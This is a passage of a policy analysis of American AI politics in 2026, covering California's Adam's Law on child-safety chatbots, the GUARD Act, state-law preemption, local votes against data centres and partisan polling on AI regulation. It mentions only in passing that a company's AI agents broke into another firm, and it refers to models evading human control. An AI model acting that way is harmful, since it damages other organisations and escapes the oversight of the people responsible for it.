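After the veto, Common Sense Media turned to a ballot measure, which would not need the governor's signature. OpenAI proposed a rival measure that largely repeated SB 243. Under both measures, the one with more votes would prevail. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their proposals, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026). OpenAI pledged at least $10 million to the joint campaign (The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*).

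The joint measure kept independent audits but dropped Common Sense's proposal to keep minors off chatbots that can have sexually explicit conversations. It also included age estimation, limits on advertising to children and rules against emotional manipulation. All of these appear in some form in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, before Californians could have voted on the measure.

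Adam's Law covers more behaviour than AB 1064 did but sets a less strict standard. Companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed conduct, but don't have to show that their chatbots are incapable of it. They must also assess risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, turn off its long-term memory for children by default and limit children to two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting (National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*). Most of these duties begin in July 2027. Adam's Law is the first American law to require independent child-safety audits, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*.

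OpenAI supported California's Adam's Law after negotiating its contents in talks that also included Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) calls OpenAI's support an abrupt change, because the company had sympathised with a moratorium on state AI laws a year earlier.

State legislatures passed more than two dozen child-safety bills on social media and AI in 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. California also imposed a four-year ban on toys containing chatbots. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 47 states and others over social media's effects on young people.

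### The GUARD Act and the limits of sympathy

Congress has been slower. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots for minors, make companies verify users' ages, and create criminal penalties for offering chatbots that have sexual conversations with children or push them towards self-harm. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, while several bereaved parents watched (Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026)).

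The unanimous vote came after concessions in an amendment, which limited age checks to companion chatbots and removed a proposed crime of merely offering a chatbot that might have sexual conversations with minors. Ted Cruz, who had introduced a competing bill, voted yes but wanted further changes. In June the sponsor of the House version was still trying to get a committee to take it up, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*.

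The Kids Online Safety Act, an older bill that deals mainly with social media, stalled in the Senate. On 30 September Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids a long debate but lets any senator refuse, and Rand Paul refused. In November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general were still urging Congress to pass the bill (Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*). Bills about harm to children get through committee more easily than bills based on forecasts of catastrophe, but one senator can still delay them.

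### What carries over to frontier AI

Adam's Law uses many of the tools that catastrophic-risk advocates want, though for a different purpose.

| Tool | How Adam's Law uses it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before release of a new or substantially changed chatbot | Models that a company uses only internally |
| Independent audit | First audit due by 2029 for existing chatbots, then every two years | Dangers unrelated to children |
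| Incident reporting | Lets the public report problems to the company and, from 2028, to the attorney general | A duty to report escapes by AI agents |
| Liability | Penalties of up to $15,000 per child, and lawsuits by families | Harm to anyone else |

Adam's Law applies according to who uses a product, regardless of how powerful the model is. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that an operator that keeps children off its service escapes nearly all the law's duties, though it must still check users' ages and explain publicly how it does so. According to Forlini, Anthropic, which doesn't allow users under 18, negotiated its way out of the law on that basis. A company that keeps children off its service could therefore train the most dangerous model in the world and have almost no duties under the law.

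Supporters of the alliance can argue that such laws get governments used to regulating AI. California's attorney general will receive audit summaries and complaints about AI products, and legislators will have seen companies accept outside scrutiny. Someone will also have to settle practical questions about audits, such as how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said in December 2026 that his colleagues were considering that question. The head of CCIA wanted lawmakers to decide first what an audit should measure (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). California's answers for chatbots could help with frontier models, but checking whether a chatbot flatters children takes different skills from checking whether a model can evade human control. The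 first audits may also come too late if dangerous systems arrive before 2029.

The opposing argument is that politicians have limited time for AI, and a legislator who has voted to protect children from chatbots can tell worried voters that she has dealt with AI. California offers some evidence against this. Newsom signed SB 53, the state's frontier safety law, within weeks of SB 243, and the California Governor's Office (2025) listed the two together in a press release. The competition for time is probably more serious in Congress, where leaders can bring few bills to the floor. Some sponsors work on both subjects, such as Hawley and Blumenthal, who introduced the Senate's bill on evaluating AI risks a month before the GUARD Act. But the other 20 senators' votes for the GUARD Act did not commit them to anything on catastrophic risk.

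Success on child safety also gives opponents of state regulation an argument. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns of "moral panic" and a patchwork of rules that companies would struggle to follow. The patchwork is a common argument for federal preemption, which could remove state frontier safety rules with or without the chatbot rules.

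### Child-safety exemptions in preemption bills

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would spare protections for minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Those three areas cover most of what catastrophic-risk advocates ask states for.

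The Trump administration has offered parents more than exemptions. In June 2026 it was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for passing the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES bill, which many performers want (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). The deal would have given both parents and artists a reason to stop opposing preemption.

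A small shift in the Senate could let a preemption bill pass. Suppose 50 senators oppose the bill, 15 of them mainly because it would override child-safety laws. Blocking it takes 41 votes, so if an exemption for those laws satisfies the 15, the remaining 35 opponents can't block it. The industry also gives up less by agreeing to the exemption as companies come to accept child-safety laws. OpenAI already supports Adam's Law, so it would give up little by letting California keep it.

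Some allies may accept this division without bargaining. Fiefia's own bill would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He withdrew it in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it. He opposes broad preemption, but told the December panel that states should keep authority over children's online safety while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This would be reasonable if Congress passed a strong law. But if Congress overrode the states and then passed a weak law, frontier developers would face few binding rules, even though children would keep their protections.

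Trahan has since proposed letting stronger state laws stand, so the danger may be smaller in the next Congress. Parents' groups also have their own reason to distrust an exemption for minors. Adam's Law relies on audits and incident reports, two of the three kinds of duty that the original FRONTIER Act would have restricted, and companies could ask a court to read the exemption narrowly. To keep parents in the coalition, advocates will probably do better with that argument than with a warning about extinction.

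## Opposition to data centres and the dispute over widening the agenda

Opponents of data centres have won binding rules faster than parents, unions or artists have, and often without going through a legislature. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided about 40 local measures on AI data centres and chose tighter limits in all but one. The movement grew largely apart from the catastrophic-risk groups, but its success has intensified a dispute within those groups over whether to join such campaigns or keep to their own subject.

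### Grievances and blocked projects

People who live near a proposed data centre mostly object to its local effects. A data centre uses a great deal of electricity, which can raise everyone's bills, and often uses water for cooling. Neighbours also complain about noise, pollution, lost farmland and officials who negotiate in secret. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the movement largely to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from a site run by Elon Musk's company xAI.

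Some of these complaints are better founded than others. The blogger Andy Masley, who also worries about catastrophic risk, argues that many claims about data centres' water use are misleading, and that people who knew all the costs and benefits would usually let the centres be built.

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The same group found that opposition blocked 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, when there were 843 opposition groups across every state except Hawaii (Tom's Hardware, *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion*, 2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that cancellations doubled in the third quarter, halting an estimated $64 billion of planned investment. These sums don't show how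 much computing power the industry lost, because a delayed project may still open and a blocked one may move. The largest cloud companies still expected to invest $745 billion in 2026.

### The November measures

Counts of the measures vary slightly, but all show voters favouring new limits in nearly every case. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 40 of 41, Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* counts 43 of 44, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counts 44 approvals. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

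The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. Eleven of the Ohio measures were bans, which passed with an average of about 73% of the vote (WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*). Places where residents had already organised against a project were more likely to hold a vote, so the results probably overstate national opposition.

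The bans affected pending projects in different ways, as WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026) and WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) show.

| Ohio city | Size of centre banned | Vote in favour | Effect on projects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trenton | Over 25 megawatts | 80% | Blocks a planned 1,000-megawatt Amazon site; a 250-megawatt one under construction is in doubt | WVXU |
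| Sunbury | Over 25 megawatts | 78% | Blocks a planned $2 billion Amazon site | Alaska Native News |
| Urbana | Over 7.5 megawatts | 77% | Unclear, because the developer is suing the city | WYSO, Alaska Native News |
| Upper Sandusky | Over 25 megawatts | 76% | None pending, since the developer had withdrawn its zoning request | Alaska Native News |

A ban often comes too late to stop a project that already has permission. State law frequently protects existing approvals, and WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that most permitted projects there are likely to go ahead. A year after Piqua's city commission approved a large data centre for Meta, voters banned such centres and recalled three commissioners, but the city didn't know whether the ban would affect Meta's project. In Urbana, the developer has offered the city $50 million to settle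 its lawsuit. If the city keeps fighting the case, it could owe more than $100 million in damages.

### Why local opposition succeeds quickly

A data centre's neighbours can see and hear what they oppose, and the decision is often up to a council whose meetings they can attend. The developer usually asks for a change, such as rezoning or annexation, so opponents have the advantage of defending the status quo. If the council ignores them, they can sometimes take the question to voters. In Upper Sandusky, residents needed 212 valid signatures to put a proposed ban on the ballot and qualified with 229.

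Ballot measures also avoid the problem of low salience. Voters decide one issue on its own, so the vote of someone who cares about it a little counts as much as the vote of someone who cares a lot.

These advantages shrink at the state level. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants to ban data centres above 25 megawatts through the state constitution. It will probably need more than 459,000 valid signatures, over 2,000 times as many as Upper Sandusky needed, and by mid-November it had collected about 150,000 (WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026)). Governors can also block restrictions. Maine's legislature was the first to pass a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it, according to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026). New York's governor, however, announced in July a one-year pause on new centres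 using 50 megawatts or more (Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026)).

Catastrophic-risk advocates can't easily copy this method. A town can refuse a building permit but can't decide how a company tests its models, and the United States has no national referendums. The local victories are also weaker evidence than they seem that a campaign can beat better-funded opponents. Campaigners claim that technology companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1, but Masley's impression is that the big AI companies mostly build somewhere else rather than fight local opposition. They couldn't avoid a federal law so easily, and would probably fight it much harder.

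### The case for a wide coalition and the case against

Alex McCoy, who led the left-wing half of the campaign group Humans First before leaving, told Transformer that the AI safety movement will never outweigh the industry's money and influence unless it allies with other constituencies. He thinks people fight hardest over harms they already feel. In his view, job losses, surveillance and data centres are "symptoms" of a group of unaccountable companies gathering enormous power, which also worries catastrophic-risk advocates. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, says advocates have to "take side roads", including the issue of data centres, to reach their goal.

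The November votes are good evidence that immediate grievances get people to act, but much weaker evidence that the same people will go on to support rules for frontier models. In *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real* (February 2026), Yglesias argued that opponents of data centres were worried about local effects, not AI. Masley cites a Heatmap poll in which very few opponents, asked to explain their views in their own words, mentioned anything resembling AI safety. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) instead treats the land disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI. Both could be partly right, but a company can remove the local complaint by paying for its own electricity and building quietly, without changing anything about its models.

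Anton Leicht made the opposing argument in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. He argues that people join a movement for a specific demand and see any change to it as betrayal, but that AI safety policy has to change with the technology. A movement that had settled on a pause at GPT-4's level would now be asking for something unworkable. Road-safety campaigners can also measure their progress by counting deaths, while supporters of AI safety can't watch the risk of extinction fall. Leicht therefore expects a popular safety movement to drift towards causes that are easier to explain, such as jobs, inequality and the environment, and eventually to drop catastrophic risk.

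He also expects it to damage the support and credibility advocates already have, because opponents would dismiss even genuine public support as astroturf, a sponsored campaign posing as a spontaneous one, and would blame respected researchers for the movement's worst members. Any alliance with data-centre opponents carries a real risk of such blame. In April 2026 an Indianapolis councilman who had approved a data centre woke to 13 gunshots and found a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" on his doorstep, according to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots*.

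### What happened to Humans First

The history of Humans First partly supports Leicht's prediction. The Center for AI Safety incubated the group and lent it money, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Humans First launched in March 2026 as a nonpartisan campaign with left and right wings. In April it became a purely conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. By July it was running a national day of protest against data centres, which looks like the drift Leicht predicted, although Kremer also argues for AI safety more broadly when she meets members of Congress.

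Critics also accused the group of astroturfing. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called it a "censorship vehicle" that the "Effective Altruist (EA) left" had disguised as a conservative cause. The New Republic's *IT’S A GOOD THING* replied that AI safety activists had started a group and handed it to conservatives, and that this was coalition-building rather than deceit. Transformer found the criticism mostly on social media and in private conversations in Washington, but thought it played a significant part in the group's decision to drop its left wing.

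The accusation doesn't seem to have hurt the local campaigns. At a Humans First protest in New Jersey, few of the demonstrators Transformer spoke to knew much about the group beyond its name. They had come to stop a particular data centre. The accusation is harder to sustain against a movement that advocates didn't start, which is a reason to work with existing local groups instead of founding new ones.

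### Whether moratoriums slow frontier training

So far, local bans seem to have moved construction more than slowed AI development. Even the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, which supports a national ban, acknowledges that some developers respond to opposition by choosing neighbouring districts with weaker protections. One developer moved a project from Memphis across the state line. Companies can also build abroad. Leicht suggested in *How AI becomes a political crisis*, a ChinaTalk interview from before the midterms, that Australia could host several gigawatts of data centre capacity fairly quickly.

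Moving still delays developers. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), how soon a data centre gets power affects its returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. A company that has to start again elsewhere may therefore lose a lot of money, even if it eventually builds the same centre.

Blocking data centres would probably slow AI progress only slightly. Masley reports that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates a one-year ban in one state would delay progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked centres elsewhere. If the delays added up across all 50 states, they would total 10 to 21 days. That sum is crude, because a shortage of computing power would get worse the longer a ban lasted. Masley thinks a national moratorium combined with strict export controls could be a reasonable policy.

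He estimates that companies train frontier models at about a dozen sites, and he knows of no local ban that has blocked one. Most restrictions affect centres that run finished models for customers. They would make AI slower and more expensive for the public while developers went on training better systems. Lower revenue might eventually leave developers less to spend on training. A ban on centres above 25 megawatts could even make oversight harder if it led companies to spread their computing over many small buildings, because frontier training is easier to locate on large campuses.

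Leicht expects supporters of a pause to disagree about what to pause. Data-centre opponents want to stop construction, and workers who fear for their jobs want to stop companies from using AI. A developer could satisfy the workers by keeping its most capable systems for internal use, which would do nothing about loss of control.

### What the newly elected candidates propose

Some candidates who campaigned against data centres do support strong safety rules. William Lawrence, a Democrat elected to the House from Michigan, centred his campaign on opposing local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, another outspoken critic of data centres, proposes to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, create an independent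 safety agency and make companies report breaches.

These cases support McCoy's view that the causes fit together, but they do not necessarily show that one leads to the other. El-Sayed built on the Sanders and Casar bill, and both he and Lawrence may have come to each position through a general distrust of technology companies. Scott Wiener, elected to the House from California, became known for writing AI safety laws. He wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that violate them.

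Other winners provide less support. Sherrod Brown, elected to the Senate from Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers", and Gina Hinojosa, the next governor of Texas, demanded an immediate moratorium on building data centres. Neither position commits them to regulating frontier models. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, promised only a conditional moratorium, which Austin Baurichter of Conserve Ohio dismissed as "political doublespeak". On the right, a preview version of Humans First's data-centre page rejects a national moratorium. None of the newly elected candidates had taken office by early December, so there are no votes on safety bills to judge them by.

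### Whether broad bills keep their safety sections

There is little evidence on whether broad bills lose their safety sections, because Congress has mostly dealt with data centres and frontier models in separate bills. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect other customers from the costs of supplying data centres. The FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model, had 11 co-sponsors. If the permit bill passes, voters who mainly object to higher energy bills may get what they want while frontier developers take on no new safety duties.

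The labour coalition's letter to Congress also fits Leicht's prediction, because safety groups signed it even though it asked for nothing specific to catastrophic risk. The Sanders and Casar bill is a counterexample, though it has not passed. It appeals to general anger at AI companies and still centres on a ban on superintelligence.

A popular data-centre law could also weaken a separate safety bill. Masley fears that voters will see a moratorium as the toughest position on AI, and that politicians who support one will feel they have done enough. New York is mild evidence against this, because it has both a frontier safety law and a pause on large data centres. But the safety law came first, so New York doesn't show whether politicians who begin with a moratorium will go on to regulate AI models.

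Leicht instead proposes a set of narrow groups, each with a real constituency and its own issue. His example is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Data-centre opponents are already such a group, and catastrophic-risk advocates could work with them on a particular bill without merging campaigns or repeating doubtful claims about water. Together they might, for instance, ask states to allow a large centre only if its operator accepts outside safety audits. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters strongly preferred data centres with AI safety rules to ones without. But the most committed opponents would probably refuse such a deal. Baurichter told WVXU that he did not want "one single shovel full of dirt moved ever again" for a data centre.

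## Support in both parties and the risk of partisan sorting

Most of the candidates who won in November after campaigning against data centres were Democrats. Their success gives catastrophic-risk advocates new allies, but it could weaken the existing support for safety rules in both parties. If partisan sorting put the parties on opposite sides of the issue, a bill could keep as many supporters as before and still lose most of its chance of becoming law.

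### Why Republican votes matter

Suppose 70% of voters support a bill and the two parties are the same size. That could mean 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans, or every Democrat and 40% of Republicans. If senators voted the way most of their own party's voters wanted, the bill would get all 100 votes in the first case and only the Democrats' votes in the second. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In the second case, the bill would therefore fall four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate.

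Government will also be divided, with a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and, if every member voted, 290 in the House. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators, a quarter of the party's senators, and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump may well veto it. In September he called fears about AI a "hoax", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, and Common Dreams quotes his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

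### Alliances in Congress

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have worked together on AI since 2023, when they proposed that an independent body should license developers of the most advanced models. Besides the GUARD Act, they have a risk evaluation bill that would make developers submit such models to a federal testing programme before release. In September 2026 Hawley began investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, just before Trump dismissed the danger. So at least one Republican senator was willing to act on AI without the president's encouragement.

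Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders have much less in common than the two senators do, yet CNA names both among the people calling for federal action. Both have backed a ban on superintelligence, though not necessarily for the same reason. The subheading of Sanders (2026), *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, lists jobs, equality, connection and democracy before "maybe the human race". Having support from both men is useful because a nervous legislator in either party can point to someone on their own side. But Bannon has no vote in Congress, and a bill needs support from the many members whose politics fall between his and Sanders's.

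Restrictions on chip exports have support much closer to the centre of each party. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both favoured adding them to the annual defence bill in November. Republicans usually cite competition with China as an argument against safety rules, but here it is an argument for regulation, which probably explains why agreement came more easily.

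On 19 November two Democratic representatives, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is an informal group that can't approve bills or send them to the floor. This one plans to endorse existing bipartisan bills, draft new ones, and bring in developers, experts and officials to brief members soon after an AI incident. Briefings held while an incident is still in the news could save some of the time that legislators usually lose before attention fades.

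Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) names 29 founding members including the co-chairs, and eight are Republicans. Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026) counts seven Republicans among 26 members, apparently leaving out the co-chairs, and describes that number as notable because the White House so firmly opposes regulation. Two other Republicans, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick, signed the September letter that urged House leaders to act. They bring the total to ten, still only about a third of the number required to override a veto.

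The members also disagree with one another. Greg Casar, who proposed the superintelligence ban with Sanders, belongs to the caucus, and so does Jay Obernolte, whose bills would override state laws on frontier models. Whitesides rejects what he calls a false choice between doing nothing and banning AI altogether. The caucus will therefore probably work on incident reporting and testing, and leave a ban to others.

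Some Republicans outside Congress have also opposed the White House. According to Politico's *Poll* (2026), Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposes Trump's attempts to override state AI laws and pushed unsuccessfully for an AI "bill of rights". The administration annoyed some of Trump's supporters by telling Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed Doug Fiefia's safety bill. Three of the eight Republicans in the caucus represent Utah.

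### Whether voters are dividing over policy

Voters may come to want different AI policies, or they may keep wanting the same policy but trust one party more to deliver it. Political scientists call the second pattern issue ownership. A legislator who worries about her own party's voters has more to fear from a split over policy.

In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, majorities of both parties supported stricter government regulation of AI, with 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favor. The 19-point gap is wider than in earlier polls on similar questions, which include a 2025 Gallup poll about keeping safety rules, a May 2026 poll reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), and an AI Policy Institute poll reported in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026).

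| Poll | Date | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Fox News | May 2026 | Put protecting the public first | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| AI Policy Institute | 2026 | Require safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | October 2026 | Regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | 19 |

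The differences in wording could explain the wider gap in October. Within the Fox poll, the parties were 6 points apart on protecting the public and about 20 apart on coordinating regulation with other countries, which six in ten Democrats favoured and six in ten Republicans opposed. The closest earlier match for the October question is one from Navigator Research, which asked whether there should be more regulation to limit AI's harm to society. 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said yes, a gap of only 4 points. The wider gap in October is some evidence of sorting, but the two results come from different pollsters with different samples.

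Pew has repeated the same questions over several years, so its data are better for tracking change, but none of the questions is directly about stricter rules. The figures come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| View | Earlier survey | Later survey |
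|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023: Republicans 59%, Democrats 46% | 2025: Republicans 50%, Democrats 51% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 2024: Republicans 70%, Democrats 54% | 2026: Republicans 61%, Democrats 74% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 2024: Republicans 60%, Democrats 59% | 2026: Republicans 53%, Democrats 65% |

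On all three questions, Democrats became more wary and Republicans less so. The biggest change, a relative shift of 29 points, was in confidence in the government. Trump replaced Biden between those two surveys, so many people were probably judging the president and not AI policy. The first row also shows that the two parties can appear united only because their views cross while moving in opposite directions. By September 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*.

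The parties are furthest apart on data centres. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans opposed having one in their community, as WSHU reported. They are closest on testing and oversight. In a May poll of Republican voters by ARI (2026), which campaigns for such rules, 85% supported independent audits of advanced AI companies. Advocates who tie a safety bill to the campaign against data centres may therefore give Republicans a new reason to oppose it.

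### Which party voters trust

Neither party had an advantage on AI for most of 2026. In a March NBC News poll, covered in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), 20% of voters thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% chose Democrats. In a July Pew survey, reported in *Appendix* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), 23% agreed with Republicans on AI policy, 22% with Democrats and 51% with neither. On the environment and climate, by comparison, Democrats led by 44% to 30%, and only 24% chose neither.

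That may have started to change in the autumn. Navigator's earlier poll put Republicans two points ahead on trust to handle AI, and a later one put Democrats nine points ahead, though the question wording may have differed. In CNN's exit poll, voters who called AI and data centres crucial to their vote backed Democratic House candidates by 66% to 31%.

The exit poll can't show that AI caused anyone to vote for a Democrat. Suppose an electorate is evenly split, nobody changes sides because of AI, and 30% of Democratic voters call the issue crucial, compared with 15% of Republican voters. Then 22.5% of all voters call it crucial, and those voters favour Democrats by two to one. CNN's figures were 23% and roughly two to one, so Democrats' greater concern about AI could explain the whole result even if the issue changed no votes.

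There are other possible explanations for the Democrats' victory. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, with the cost of living, tariffs and the military action against Iran all counting against him. Its exit poll found that most Republicans opposed a data centre near them, but they still mostly voted Republican.

There is slightly better evidence that data centres mattered. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which opponents of data centres preferred Democratic House candidates by 48% to 25%. The association remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But they asked about data centres and voting intentions at the same time, and distrust of Trump or of technology billionaires could have influenced both. Only 13% of respondents gave broad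 distrust of AI and its industry as a reason for their opposition.

### How leaders' positions reach voters

Most people lack the time to study a technical issue, so many take cues from politicians they like or dislike, which political scientists call elite cues. While leaders of both parties say similar things, or say nothing, party loyalty gives voters no reason to disagree. Once the leaders take opposite sides, people who follow politics are the first to notice and adjust their views, and others do so later.

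Partisan cues already have a strong effect on answers about AI. In a survey described in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 73% of Democrats said Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump, compared with 8% of Republicans. That 65-point gap is more than three times the gap on stricter regulation, and not far below the gaps of 75 or 76 points on immigration and the economy. Voters would probably divide far more over a bill they know as Trump's or Sanders's than over a description of its contents.

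Climate change is the usual cautionary example of where partisan sorting can lead. *The Politicization of Climate Change* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) used Gallup surveys to track the share of Americans who thought the effects of global warming had already begun. Between 2001 and 2010, that share rose from about 60% to 70% among Democrats and fell from about half to about 30% among Republicans. More education was associated with greater concern among Democrats but not among Republicans, so explaining the science better was unlikely to close the gap.

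In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins combined 74 surveys to find out what made public concern rise and fall. Political leaders' statements and the state of the economy mattered most, while extreme weather had no clear effect. This suggests that more AI incidents may not keep the parties together, although a company's admission that its AI agents broke into another firm is harder to explain away than extreme weather.

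Republicans may also have been reacting against Democrats. Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, found that climate coverage carried more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and that Republican scepticism grew in response to the Democratic messages. If so, prominent Democrats can make an issue partisan by leading on it, even if Republican leaders say little, which is a risk for the Sanders and Casar bill.

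AI resembles climate change in that the danger lies mostly in the future, experts are the main source of warnings, and the companies that would bear the costs are rich. Trump has used the word "hoax" for both. People's other priorities are also dividing by party. According to Daily Sabah, Republicans care more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats more about environmental harm.

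Republican voters are hearing mixed messages about AI because Hawley, Bannon and DeSantis disagree with Trump and Johnson. A third of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that the administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all. AI also has no home region like coal country, and a leading developer, Anthropic, pays for campaigns in favour of rules. These differences from climate change give advocates time, though perhaps not much. In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker, appeared with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, in a television advertisement calling for action on climate change, but three years later, when he was running for president, he said he regretted it.

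### Reclaiming the issue or using the majority

The Alliance for a Better Future has urged Republicans to reclaim AI from the Democrats, and the election result gives them a self-interested reason to try. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that the party's "beat China" message had not resonated where it most needed to. In an April survey for Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026), more Republicans favoured stricter rules than opposed them, even when they were warned that the United States might lose its lead to China.

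Candidates who change their minds late may get little credit. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that Democrats had taken up the issue of data centres about a year before the vote, while Governor Greg Abbott of Texas and the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, changed their positions abruptly as the backlash grew. Both men lost. Abbott's opponent called his halt to new permits a pause "in name only". Texans had many other reasons to vote as they did, but Republicans who hope to be known for AI safety by 2028 would be wise to take up the issue before the campaign begins.

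The rival strategy is to use the Democratic majority while it lasts. Casar wants the House to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas. Democrats can hold hearings, demand documents and refuse to pass preemption without Republican help. They also gained full control of six more state governments. But they don't yet agree on how to organise in Congress. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

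The majority is much less useful for passing a federal law. Suppose a strict bill written by Democrats alone has a 5% chance of becoming law before the next president takes office, and a milder one with Republican sponsors has a 25% chance. The strict bill is the better bet only if it would do more than five times as much good. Democrats could still pass it through the House to have a tested text ready for 2029. But if they campaign on it in the meantime, they give Republican voters a cue to oppose it.

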